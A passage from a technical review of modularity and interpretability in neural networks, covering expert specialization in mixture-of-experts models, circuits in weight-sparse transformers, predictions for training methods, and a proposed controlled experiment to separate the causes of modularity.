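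In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution on texts about mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects, and selected the top 6.25 percent for each subject. The sets selected from two samples of the same subject overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, while sets from different subjects overlapped by 15 to 24 percent, which is still two to four times the overlap expected by chance.

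Many of the neurons for a subject were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. This helps explain the disagreement, since a model can send text on a subject to particular experts more often without any expert being dedicated to that subject. It also means that the model didn't specialize along the boundaries that developers drew between experts.

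Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and tasks that required written answers shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons. So some apparent specialization in a subject may be specialization in a question format.

Models without experts can also become easier to take apart if training limits their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

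These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. They could do the task with every other part of the network frozen at its average activity, and deleting them severely damaged performance. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't determine how compactly a network performs a task.

A compact circuit isn't necessarily isolated. The main components of the circuit for quotation marks had 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit used only nine. The others could serve different tasks, so changing a component might affect those tasks too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. But it notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

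An understandable circuit can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. One model from Gao and colleagues estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so decomposability helped people predict the mistake here but did not prevent it.

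Greater sparsity made the models worse at predicting code, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Predictions for current training methods

The mechanisms in the earlier sections lead to different predictions for different features of AI training:

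| Feature of training | Route it engages | Expected direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass training on broad data | Wide coverage, and fewer examples needed when parts are reused | More factoring, some specialization, little effect on whether parts work alone | Redhardt and colleagues' plain networks generalized better with more tasks, but had no test of separate parts |
| Weight decay | A cost on connections | Removes unused connections, with little other effect | L2 penalties had modest or no effects in small networks |
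| Reinforcement learning on many tasks | Interference, and changing goals if tasks come in long blocks | Shared parts for common subtasks, with separation where tasks conflict and capacity is short | Indirect, from the small recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues |
| Long tuning on one goal | Loss of any pressure from changing goals | Slow growth of connections between parts | Simulated evolution lost modularity under a fixed goal, but Zhou and colleagues found little reorganization after pretraining |
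| Expert layers | Boundaries that developers chose to save computation | Specialization, but not parts that work alone | Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues |

The prediction about expert layers has the best support, because Wang and colleagues compared large models that differed only in how they were trained to use their experts. Theory and several experiments support the prediction about broad data fairly well for factoring, but the evidence for specialization is weak.

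Long gradient training on a fixed goal could slowly add connections between modules, as simulated evolution did. But when Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance, the median correlations between successive checkpoints were 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining and above 0.99 during post-training, the later stages that adapt a model for use. Post-training therefore seems to keep most of the organization formed in pretraining. The high correlations may partly reflect smaller changes between checkpoints, and a stable ranking doesn't rule out new connections between modules.

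The prediction about reinforcement learning is closer to a guess. If each batch mixes many tasks, the goal hardly changes from step to step, so the argument from changing goals doesn't apply. Large models may also have enough spare capacity to learn the same subtask several times, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did with addition.

### An experiment to tell the routes apart

Most existing studies change several things at once, or measure modularity without comparing networks that fit their data equally well. A cheap experiment on the two-digit task could avoid both problems. The baseline would be a plain network with ample hidden units, a fixed goal and no penalty, trained on 82 pairs. Every run would stop at the same training loss, not counting any penalty, and that loss would have to be one that the smallest network can reach. The researchers would then change one condition at a time:

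| Condition | Comparison | Prediction if the route works |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | 82 pairs that connect all the digits, or 82 that leave the two zeros isolated | Connected pairs improve factoring but not specialization |
| Penalty | None, L2, L1 or weighted activity | L1 and weighted activity increase specialization, but L2 doesn't |
| Capacity | Many hidden units, or barely enough | Scarce units increase specialization |
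| Goals | f(a) + g(b) throughout, or αf(a) + βg(b) with changing α and β, ending at 1 and 1 | Changing goals make parts easier to edit |

Keeping the number of pairs at 82 separates the effect of coverage from the effect of the amount of data. The targets with changing α and β should have the same average size as the fixed ones. The earlier experiment with pairs of handwritten digits didn't ensure this.

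Each of the three properties needs its own measurement. For factoring, let y(a, b) be the network's output, and calculate

$$D=y(a,b)-y(a,b')-y(a',b)+y(a',b')$$

for many choices of the four digits, including missing pairs. D is always zero if the output is a sum of a function of a and a function of b. This test doesn't use the correct answers, so it measures the form of the network's function separately from its success.

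To test for specialization, the researchers could search for parts among combinations of units, as Saha and colleagues did, and then disable those parts on pairs that the search didn't use. They should run the same search on untrained networks and on networks that memorized random answers, because work by Lepori and colleagues and by Filan and colleagues shows that both kinds can look modular.

To test whether parts work alone, researchers could switch off the part for b and see whether the output still varies with a as f does. They could then change g, retrain only the part for b, and check that the answers are right for every value of a. A network that passes the test for specialization could still fail this one.

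Two further tests need no extra training runs. To test the argument about broad minima, the researchers could make small random changes to the trained networks and see whether the loss rises less in the more modular ones. To imitate selection by developers, they could pick the quarter of the networks that did best on half of the missing pairs. They would then check whether these networks are more modular than the rest and also do better on the other half of the pairs.

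The digit experiment should also be repeated with small and large starting weights. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* reports that, when training switched from one task to another and back, a modular recurrent network and an undivided one performed similarly in one regime, set by the scale of the weights. If the digit experiment used only that regime, it could miss a real effect.

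They would also need many runs, because results can differ greatly between seeds, as they did in the grammar experiments. About 24 runs per condition, which is easy with networks of this size, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the share of modular networks at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on two. Dorrell and colleagues showed that penalising activity favours separate units only if the training data include enough extreme combinations. The researchers should therefore also test the weighted-activity penalty with and without the pairs whose digits are both very low or both very high.

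Parts of this experiment have already been done on larger models. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models at similar losses, and Wang and colleagues changed how experts trained while keeping the architecture and data the same. The next step would be to vary only data coverage, by training two language models on equal amounts of text and leaving certain combinations of subject and task out of one model's data.
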